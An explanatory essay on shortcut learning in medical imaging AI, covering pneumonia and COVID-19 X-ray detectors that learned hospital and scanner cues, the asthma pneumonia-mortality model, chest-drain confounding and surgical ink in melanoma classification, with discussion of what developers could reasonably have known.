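These networks show only that the information was available, much as the compression traces were in the experiment by Stojnić's group. In a 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech used heatmaps to examine what a pneumonia model responds to. The model estimated a 5% risk for one NIH scan, which put the patient in the top few per cent by risk, yet it counted the most suspicious parts of the lung as evidence against pneumonia. The lower edges of the image contributed most to the score. On other scans, the model responded to the word "PORTABLE" or to the left-right markers. Heatmaps are inexact, as Zech and colleagues acknowledge, but these fit the results of the prevalence experiment.

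An external test might not expose a model's reliance on the portable label. Staff everywhere use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so this cue would probably keep working at a new hospital. The same could be true of chest drains, which show that doctors have already treated a collapsed lung.

Later image collections contain similar traces. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of four public datasets a chest X-ray came from. They gave all the images the same format and size, then removed everything except the heart and lungs. Their best network was still right 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also got nearly perfect results with four such datasets. The task gets harder with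 more sources. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier using the internal features of large medical models identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 86% accuracy, and the institution from 37 options with 47% accuracy.

In 2026 two groups searched inside networks for the parts responsible for shortcuts. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, 2026) examined a network's 144 attention heads, which determine what parts of an image it draws information from. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text. After the researchers digitally painted over the corner, the head gave more weight to the lungs.

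This network was trained on everyday photographs, however, so the head may respond to any small, high-contrast detail. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also switched off the same head in a network trained for X-ray diagnosis. That network's answer changed for 5% of the images, and no more often for images where the head had focused on the corner. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with a classifier that makes little use of the text.

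Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths of a network trained on X-rays and medical text. They trained the classifiers on scans from a Spanish hospital where two makes of scanner had each produced about half the images. One make produced 219 of the training scans labelled as showing a collapsed lung, and the other produced 29.

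The classifiers became confident at an early layer, as one would expect if the cue were scanner noise spread across the whole image. But images from one make of scanner also had an "R" in the corner, and the group concluded that its evidence could not show which cue the classifiers used. Researchers can therefore identify where such information appears in a network, but they have not yet traced a pneumonia detector's reliance on the hospital from the pixels to the diagnosis.

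### Thirty-nine cases and three ways of labelling

Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana scans were labelled as pneumonia, so the external scores in the 2018 study are imprecise. The 95% interval for the pooled model's score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The whole interval is well below the model's internal score of 0.931, but it is too wide to rank the three models reliably. The pooled model scored higher in Indiana than either model trained at one hospital. It was trained on more scans and more kinds of patient, so it may have learned more about lungs even as it learned to recognise the hospital. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it damaged the model.

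The hospitals' labels also meant slightly different things. In Indiana, people assigned them after reading the radiologists' reports, while NIH used a text-mining program. For Mount Sinai, Zech's group trained its own program on 405 reports and counted a scan as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. An earlier preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, gives the program's results on 122 hand-labelled reports. The program correctly identified 34 of the 41 positive reports and 74 of the 81 negative ones.

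The program's mistakes do not explain Mount Sinai's high rate, since 41 out of 122 is also 34%. The loose definition may explain part of it, and so may the patients' condition, since most of the scans came from people too ill to travel to the X-ray department. To the extent that the definition is responsible, a model that recognises Mount Sinai is predicting how people labelled the scan, and the 51% in the calculation above is partly the chance that a radiologist mentions pneumonia.

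### A sound inference and an unsound claim

The pooled model's use of the hospital was reasonable by the Bayes-optimal test. As long as the prevalences hold, using both the hospital and the lungs produces fewer errors at NIH and Mount Sinai than using the lungs alone. The model also passes the evidence test for those two hospitals, because nothing in their data contradicted the link between hospital and pneumonia. But two hospitals are far too few to show what prevalence to expect at a third. A statistician would have asked for the local rate before giving a probability, whereas the network had to score every scan and had no way to obtain that rate.

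Some correlations are worth learning because they hold almost everywhere. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of age, since older adults generally have a higher risk of pneumonia. The hospital's identity is useful only where someone has measured the local pneumonia rate.

People who presented 0.931 as a measure of diagnostic skill would be making a separate, unsound inference that the network does not make. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital the patient is in, so identifying it from a metal token adds nothing. The relevant figure for that doctor is the AUC among Mount Sinai patients, 0.805.

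Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, extended this reasoning to patients' medical histories. They estimated each patient's risk from earlier discharge notes, then tested an X-ray model on ill and healthy patients whose estimated risks matched. The AUC for collapsed lung fell from 0.879 to 0.722, and it also fell for the other 12 labels. The model may have been inferring the history from the image, but Wang and colleagues point out that healthy patients with a worrying history may also have X-rays that are harder to read. Their method can't separate the two explanations.

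### What a developer could have known in 2018

Zech's group tested its models at another hospital and published the disappointing result, as a careful developer should. The negligence question is about a hypothetical company that sold such a model in 2018 based on its score of 0.931.

The company would have had some warning. In 2011 Torralba and Efros popularised a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a program guesses which collection a photograph came from. Dack and Dai describe the program's success as rather surprising, even with the simpler methods of the time. A 2017 study of eye disease, which Zech and colleagues cite, found AUCs ranging from 0.889 to 0.983 at outside hospitals. But Zech's group knew of no earlier study that had tested X-ray networks on outside data, and it added the hospital-only rule only after outsiders had reviewed its analysis. If specialists looking for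 this problem did not think of the rule at first, a company's failure to think of it is weak evidence of carelessness.

The simplest precautions required no such insight. Counting the labels from each hospital would have exposed the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%, and calculating the AUC separately for each hospital takes a few lines of code. The burden in the Hand formula is then close to zero, so even a small chance of missed pneumonia would make skipping these steps negligent. An external test was also easier than usual. NIH had already released its scans, so a company that had trained a model on another hospital's patients could have tested it on them without negotiating for records. Missing the inverted colours at Mount Sinai would have been easier to excuse, although looking at some scans from each department would have revealed them.

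Repairing the model was harder than detecting the problem. Zech's group had balanced the prevalences by choosing which patients to include, but Jabbour and colleagues doubt that this would work across many hospitals, where developers may have too few scans or may not know the rates. They tried another method on patients with acute respiratory failure. They first trained a network to recognise pneumonia on data without a misleading correlation, then retrained only its last layer to diagnose heart failure on data in which the disease was correlated with being over 63. On test patients among whom this correlation did not hold, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for ordinary training. The method requires a related task whose data lack the same correlation.

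### When the external average misleads

An external test would have exposed the pooled model's inflated score, but the test's result is still an average over patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT studied what such an average can hide. They trained 1,800 models on four public datasets to detect any abnormality in a chest X-ray, then tested them on 71,433 scans from a hospital in Boston. Models that were more accurate on the original datasets were usually more accurate in Boston too, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a set of Boston scans on which the pattern reversed, and found one containing 55,000 scans, about three-quarters of the total, where the correlation was −0.60.

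Both results can be true. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on the original data, and both are then tested on 100 scans in Boston. On 77 of them, A gets 60 right and B gets 63. On the other 23, A gets 21 right and B gets 12. A is more accurate overall, with 81 right to B's 75, although B did better on the larger group.

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75% figure comes from the chest X-rays, and the lower figures from other kinds of data. The 75% figure describes a trend across many models, so it does not mean the top model came last for each of those patients.

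The researchers also chose the scans because they reversed the trend, but the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of the search. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen sets of scans and almost disappeared on the scans that models most often got wrong. The reversal also held for models that weren't used to choose the scans. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations but could not say which cues were responsible, and they note that many may be invisible to people. A hospital choosing between two models can't repeat a search that used 1,800 models, but it can compare the two separately for each scanner, department and group of patients in its records.

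## COVID-19 detectors trained on mismatched sources

Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, but each hospital supplied scans with and without it. By contrast, researchers trained many COVID-19 detectors in 2020 on data in which nearly all the positive X-rays came from one source and nearly all the negative ones from another. A model could therefore predict nearly every label from the source alone.

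The positive X-rays usually came from a collection that Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) describe in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*. They began releasing it in mid-February 2020, when there was no other public set of COVID-19 X-rays designed for machine learning. They took the images from journal articles and websites such as Radiopaedia, where doctors post instructive cases. By September they had 679 frontal X-rays from 412 people in 26 countries. Most showed COVID-19, and most of the rest showed other kinds of pneumonia, so developers had to find X-rays of healthy lungs elsewhere.

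One group combined 50 COVID-19 images from this collection with 50 X-rays of healthy children from another public dataset and reported 98% accuracy. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) lists this study among several with similar designs.

The best-known detector was COVID-Net (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020). Its dataset, COVIDx, combined five public repositories and included 266 COVID-19 patients (358 images), 8,066 patients without pneumonia, and 5,538 with other kinds of pneumonia. All the patients without pneumonia and nearly all those with other kinds came from a single repository based on the NIH scans. COVID-Net classified 93.3% of the test images correctly.

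### Why such data cannot separate disease from source

Suppose every positive image comes from source 1 and every negative image from source 2. Then for any image x in the collection

P(COVID-19 | x) = P(source 1 | x)

A developer who wanted to detect COVID-19 and one who wanted to identify each image's source would train on the same images with the same labels. The data do not show which task the labels are for, so a larger network or longer training cannot resolve the ambiguity.

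Some invented numbers show the consequences. A certain style of left-right marker appears on 90% of images from source 1 and 5% of images from source 2, whatever the patient's health. Haze in the lungs appears in 60% of COVID-19 patients and 10% of other people, wherever they are X-rayed. In the collected data, the two cues multiply the odds of COVID-19 by

Marker: 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

Haze: 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

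The marker looks like three times as strong a sign of disease as the haze. A learner could find out that the marker is not a sign of disease only by comparing ill and healthy patients from the same source, and no source in the data includes both.

A patient with clear lungs is X-rayed at a third hospital, which puts this marker on every X-ray and where half the patients tested have COVID-19. If the training data had equal numbers of positives and negatives, the learned odds of COVID-19 are 18 × (0.4 / 0.9) = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The correct odds are 0.4 / 0.9, a probability of 31%. A doctor would disregard the marker, but only because doctors know what markers are for, and the training data doesn't contain that knowledge.

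The usual repairs fail when source and diagnosis coincide perfectly. Zech's group could balance the rates of pneumonia across hospitals only because each hospital had patients with and without it. Another approach trains a network so that its internal features no longer reveal the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that this cannot work on such data, because removing information about the source also removes information about the diagnosis.

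COVIDx was slightly better than this worst case because its negatives included some patients with other kinds of pneumonia from Cohen's collection, the source of many of the positives. But these patients were a tiny share of the negatives, so getting them wrong had little effect on a network's performance.

### Detecting the source with the lungs blacked out

In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni took X-rays from Cohen's collection and three other public datasets, covered the centre of every image with a black square that hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which dataset each image came from. For each pair of datasets, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. A detector could therefore have scored very well on mismatched data without seeing much of the lungs.

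Maguolo and Nanni then trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the lungs covered, and took the negative test images from a dataset left out of training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68, depending on the dataset, and the networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. They suggest that the networks had learned what the negative datasets looked like and labelled anything that looked different as COVID-19, because Cohen's images came from all over the world and had no distinctive look of their own. The AUC was lowest on the dataset of children's X-rays, which looked least like the others.

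In a stricter test, Cohen and colleagues used their own collection to train simple classifiers to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, then tested them on images from a continent left out of the classifiers' training data. The best average AUC was 0.58, barely above chance. The estimate is rough because there were only 27 negative images, but it is far from the accuracies above 90% that other groups were reporting.

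### The audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee

DeGrave's group examined what detectors trained this way had learned. Developers had mostly published instructions rather than finished models, so the group trained its own networks by the same methods. It used 408 images from Cohen's collection as positives and 112,120 images from NIH as negatives. For an external test, it used X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

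The networks did very well on unseen images from the original sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. This presumably means half their advantage over guessing, because halving the AUC itself would leave it at or below chance. On that reading, a network with an AUC of 0.99 on the original sources would drop to about 0.75 on the Spanish images.

The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They checked this because journals tend to print clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. Some of the Spanish patients might therefore have had COVID-19 without any visible sign of it, which could have caused a gap even without shortcut learning. The gap also remained with simpler networks.

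Three further checks were designed to identify the cues themselves. One used saliency maps, a kind of heatmap. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted left-right markers, image edges, the diaphragm, and arrows like those authors draw on journal figures.

For the second check, the researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images while another learns to tell the altered images from real ones. They trained it to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa. It changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably put the altered images in the opposite class. They therefore relied mostly on features that the network had changed, though this doesn't show how much each change mattered.

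In the third check, the researchers isolated one cue by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their original value for the positive one. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. One pair of images can't give the average effect, but it shows that a marker could greatly change the model's diagnosis.

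DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts in a dataset that drew both groups from one region of Spain, but networks trained on it also did well on internal tests and poorly on the other dataset. The positives came from several hospitals in 2020, and the negatives came from a single hospital in earlier years.

### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Some cues, probably including the portable label on pneumonia scans, still help predict the diagnosis at a new hospital, so an external test does not reveal that a network relies on them. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of a patient's sex. If men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, a network that recognises sex will do better than chance at both. They found that networks could recognise both sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in images from new hospitals. Patient positioning also differed between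 positives and negatives in a similar way in both of their datasets.

The direction matters because staff usually X-ray patients who can stand from behind, and patients in bed from the front. An early Italian study shows how informative this can be. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, took part of their training data from a hospital near Milan. There, 87 of 115 COVID-19 patients had bedside X-rays, compared with 16 of the 115 patients without the disease, whom the hospital had X-rayed a year earlier. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is the average of the share of ill patients who have it and the share of healthy patients who lack it. A program that recognised only bedside X-rays would therefore score

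AUC = ½ (87/115 + 99/115) ≈ 0.81

A detector that relies on whether the patient is in bed would score the same at any other hospital where being in bed is linked to COVID-19 in the same way, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows whether the patient is in bed.

The remedy is to test the model on positive and negative patients from the same source, X-rayed in the same way. Castiglioni and colleagues tested their model on 110 patients from another hospital, in Monza, which had also supplied training data. All 110 had arrived with suspected COVID-19 within the same six days, and all had bedside X-rays, so the model could not use the source or direction of the images to identify cases. The AUC was again 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.87. The model detected 80% of the cases, and two radiologists who saw only the images each detected 64%, with broadly similar rates of false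 alarms. The sample is small, with only 36 negative patients, but this result is better evidence of diagnostic skill than 98% on mismatched data.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. Half of the performance was lost at new hospitals, and they attribute part of the rest to cues such as positioning. The loss at new hospitals is well supported. Their explanation of the remaining performance is plausible but unmeasured, because a network that can recognise a patient's sex does not necessarily use it to diagnose COVID-19.

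### Sharpness and contrast in COVIDx

Cropping out markers and borders would still leave differences in how the machines produce and process images. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found a way to look for these differences before anyone trains a detector. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays from Boston into two groups and altered the sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only about sharpness, since nobody in either group was ill. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way.

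Before using these networks, the researchers tested them on data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The networks could barely separate the two groups, with AUCs close to 0.5, so COVID-19 itself did not alter sharpness or contrast much. When the researchers deliberately introduced a difference in the images, the networks separated the groups perfectly.

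They then applied the networks to four other datasets. In a later, much larger version of COVIDx, sharpness alone separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast alone with an AUC of 0.81. In three datasets that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

The researchers also trained one detector on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on the three curated datasets.

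| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The detector with the perfect internal score was close to useless on data from other sources. Zhang and colleagues did not show that sharpness and contrast caused the whole drop, because COVIDx may contain other shortcuts. One of the three curated datasets came from the same Valencian project that supplied DeGrave's Spanish positives. Zhang's group used the project's own negatives, which came from the same hospitals and months as the positives, whereas DeGrave's group used older negatives from a single hospital. This suggests that matching positives and negatives matters more than the quality of either set.

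### None of 62 models fit for clinical use

These faults were common. A team led by the University of Cambridge searched for every paper from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. The search returned 2,212 studies. After two rounds of screening, the team reviewed 62 in detail and found none of the 62 models fit for clinical use.

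Of the 62 papers, 48 reported only an internal test. One claimed an external test but used a dataset that contained its training images. The team used the name "Frankenstein datasets" for collections like this, which combine other datasets under a new name. Sixteen papers took their comparison patients from a set of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. Michael Roberts, the review's first author, said such a model would be useful only "to tell the difference between children and adults".

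Existing checklists would have helped reviewers find much of this. PROBAST, published in 2019, helps reviewers judge whether a prediction model's patients, predictors, outcomes or analysis could bias its results. By its criteria, 55 of the 62 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one of these areas, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. CLAIM, published in 2020, lists what a paper on AI in medical imaging should report, including where the data came from and how the authors chose the final model.

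The reviewers screened 254 deep learning papers using eight items from the CLAIM checklist and excluded 215. The excluded papers were too poorly documented to reproduce, but their models were not necessarily bad. The university's announcement that none of more than 300 models was suitable therefore goes further than the detailed review, which covered 62.

### Sound learning from indefensible data

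A network that recognised the source made a sound inference by the Bayes-optimal test, since no rule could make fewer errors on the collected data. It also passes the evidence test when the sources are perfectly mismatched, because no image in the data was a counterexample. COVIDx contained a little contrary evidence, but hardly enough to blame a learner for missing it. Doing better required knowing what the labels meant, which the network's training did not provide.

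The developers had that knowledge, and they had warnings. Zech and colleagues had demonstrated the hospital shortcut two years earlier. An early copy of the notes to Cohen's collection, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *COVID-19 image data collection*, includes a request not to claim diagnostic performance without a clinical study. Between March and May 2020, several radiology societies advised doctors not to diagnose COVID-19 from imaging alone.

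The emergency is a partial defence, because reasonable care depends on the circumstances. In March 2020 laboratory tests were scarce and hospitals were overwhelmed. The COVID-Net project page advertises a talk on how the team built the model in seven days. If the detectors worked, delay could have led to deaths, which raises the burden of a slow precaution such as a clinical trial. The emergency does little to excuse skipping a quick precaution, such as blacking out the lungs in the images and retraining. That takes perhaps a day and helps to show whether the detector works.

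Data scarcity excuses some developers more than others. Cohen and colleagues report that many doctors were reluctant to share images even when patients consented, and that researchers needed separate ethics approval at each hospital. A computer scientist with no hospital partner may have had no matched negatives to use. But in Monza, Castiglioni's group collected data from 135 positive and 135 negative patients at one emergency department in the first 13 days of March. Scarcity can justify training on poor data, but it doesn't justify presenting the result as diagnostic accuracy.

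Most of these models were also only research projects. Wang, Lin and Wong called COVID-Net "by no means a production-ready solution", and its project page carried a warning against using it for self-diagnosis. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". The school also reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. If no patient was harmed, the only remaining question is whether the developers took reasonable care.

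COVID-Net's developers took more care than many. They released the scripts that built their dataset and checked which parts of the images the network relied on. But they concluded from several example images that it was not using markers or other artefacts. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only with many. The check was worthwhile, but it covered too few images to support such a firm conclusion.

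A company that sold a detector based on such an internal score would have had a much weaker case, particularly after Maguolo and Nanni published their test in April 2020. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify likely confounders.

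*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that automatically flags unusual images and erases printed text and markers. In tests, it completely cleaned 88.5% of X-rays, and another 8.9% had nothing to remove. But if all the ill patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, training on even perfectly clean images cannot separate the effects of the disease from other differences between the sources.

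## Medical models misled by traces of earlier care

Taking ill and healthy patients from the same hospital removes the differences between sources, but the hospital's records can still mislead a model. Doctors act on what they suspect by sending some patients straight to intensive care, putting tubes into others, and drawing on the skin around moles they plan to remove. Data collected afterwards contain the effects of these decisions as well as signs of disease, and a model can use either to predict the label.

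This becomes a problem when developers want the model to help before a doctor has acted. The model learned from patients whose condition someone had already noticed, but it then has to assess patients before anyone has noticed theirs. Earlier care can mislead the model by changing the patient's outcome, as intensive care does, or by leaving a visible mark on the image.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

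*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died (10.9%). It listed 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood test results and previous illnesses.

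Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On another of the project's datasets, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that weights each fact and adds up the results. On the 14,199 patients, their lead in AUC was only about 0.02.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a program researchers were testing that expressed what it learned as readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, sometimes directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

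Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 30% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if sent home, 6% die in intensive care, and 90% receive intensive care. The death rate in the records is then

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 30% = 8.4%

If 11% of other patients die, the records correctly show that asthma patients die less often. But a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of that prediction would expose them to the 30% risk. The model estimated P(death | asthma) under the usual care, but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, sent home).

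None of the 46 facts recorded what treatment a patient received, so a learner could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of care. For the same reason, the data could not confirm the doctors' explanation. An internal test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that a model scores better on the test set if it learns the asthma rule. It would probably score better on an external test too, if other hospitals also treat asthma patients quickly.

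The asthma rule passes both the Bayes-optimal test and the evidence test as a prediction of who will die under existing care. That is the right prediction for some purposes. Caruana gives the example of an insurer setting prices, whose forecasts would be more accurate with the rule.

### Why the researchers withheld the neural network

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too. They knew they could try removing asthma from the data or retraining without asthma patients, but they withheld the networks because they could not tell what else needed repairing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

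Changing the asthma entry in some patients' records and comparing the network's predictions before and after would have shown whether it used the rule. But that check works only for cues someone has thought of, and the researchers were also worried about cues nobody had noticed.

They had good reason to worry. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the same patients. It calculates

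log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A doctor can inspect each curve and flatten or redraw any that would be dangerous to use. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making it readable reduced its accuracy little or not at all.

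The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The project had readable models in the 1990s too, but nobody recognised these two patterns then, so a readable model helps only if it displays the pattern and someone questions it.

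The model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. This suggests that doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked well.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. An X-ray taken after treatment can therefore show both the collapsed lung and the drain.

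In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied hidden stratification, in which one label covers groups of patients for whom a model performs very differently. One of their examples was a network that Zech trained on the NIH X-rays to reproduce a well-known published model. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

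The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% had a drain. If both groups are compared with the same patients without a collapsed lung, then

overall AUC = w × AUC with drains + (1 − w) × AUC without drains

where w is the share of collapsed lungs that have a drain. At w = 0.8, treated patients count four times as much as untreated ones. (The formula gives 0.91 instead of the reported 0.87, so the comparison groups probably differed somewhat.) A doctor who wants help finding collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed should look at the 0.77. As Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, an untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign.

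Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so this cue still works at a new hospital. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and NIH. Each test compared 300 images of collapsed lungs with 300 images that showed neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The table gives the AUCs for networks trained on 24,000 images.

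| Collapsed lungs in the test | Stanford | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

A developer who tested only the mixed group would see the AUC fall from 0.81 at Stanford to 0.74 at NIH. Falls of that size are common when a model is tested at a new hospital, so this one wouldn't suggest a problem with drains. The AUC of 0.66 for patients without drains appears only if someone scores them separately.

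These gaps do not prove that the networks relied on the drain, since the collapsed lungs that doctors choose to drain may also be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its models gave images with a drain a higher probability of showing a collapsed lung, even when the lung had not collapsed.

### Finding hidden subgroups and repairing the model

A model can do badly on a subgroup without using any shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. They describe three ways to look for such subgroups. Experts can decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test data, someone can look through the model's errors for a pattern, or a program can group images that the network represents in similar ways.

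Experts may leave out an important group, and a person looking through errors may overlook a rare one. Automatic grouping worked fairly well for drains. The program found a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, it failed to separate the groups that mattered. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such programs can work poorly because training encourages networks to discard variation that doesn't help with the task. The networks' internal features may then no longer distinguish the group someone is looking for.

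Developers who know about the drains can try several repairs. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains and still reported AUCs above 0.94. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, reports that the medical AI company Lunit found the same shortcut in one of its models and added artificial examples of collapsed lungs to the training data. Kooi also suggests adding many normal X-rays that contain tubes, which would weaken the link between the tube and the label.

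Another company, Annalise.ai, trained its product to recognise 124 findings, with drains labelled separately. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 X-ray examinations. For simple collapsed lungs, which have not pushed the heart and windpipe to one side, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 when no drain was present. The company funded the study and employed most of its authors, and the test data came from the same population as the training data. Even so, the result shows that a network can detect collapsed lungs without relying on drains. The NIH network's AUC of 0.77 therefore probably reflects its training data more than any limit on what an X-ray can show.

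The study also offers a little evidence for labelling subgroups. The largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright, the only tested subgroup that the training labels did not cover. But collapsed lungs are harder to see when a patient is lying down, which alone could explain the drop.

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tried a fix that doesn't require labeling the cue on every training image. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the misleading link, then trained a second network on the full data while making its internal predictions match the teacher's. In many of their tests, the second network did about as well as one trained entirely on clean data. The method still requires a clean set, which is hard to assemble without knowing what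 the cue is.

### Surgical ink and a melanoma classifier

Before removing a suspicious mole, a doctor may mark the skin around it with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether such marks affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths with their diagnoses.

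The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) before and after marking the skin with ink. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network detected, and specificity is the share of benign moles it classified as benign.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
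| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

False alarms rose from 17 to 58 of the 107 benign moles when the ink was added, and fell to three after cropping. The AUC changed much less because it compares marked melanomas with marked benign moles. The ink raised the scores of both, so the network still ranked most pairs correctly, but many benign moles scored above the fixed threshold for a warning.

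This is stronger evidence of cause than the comparison of patients with and without drains, because each lesion served as its own control. Winkler and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin, which may be why the cropped images did better than the unmarked ones.

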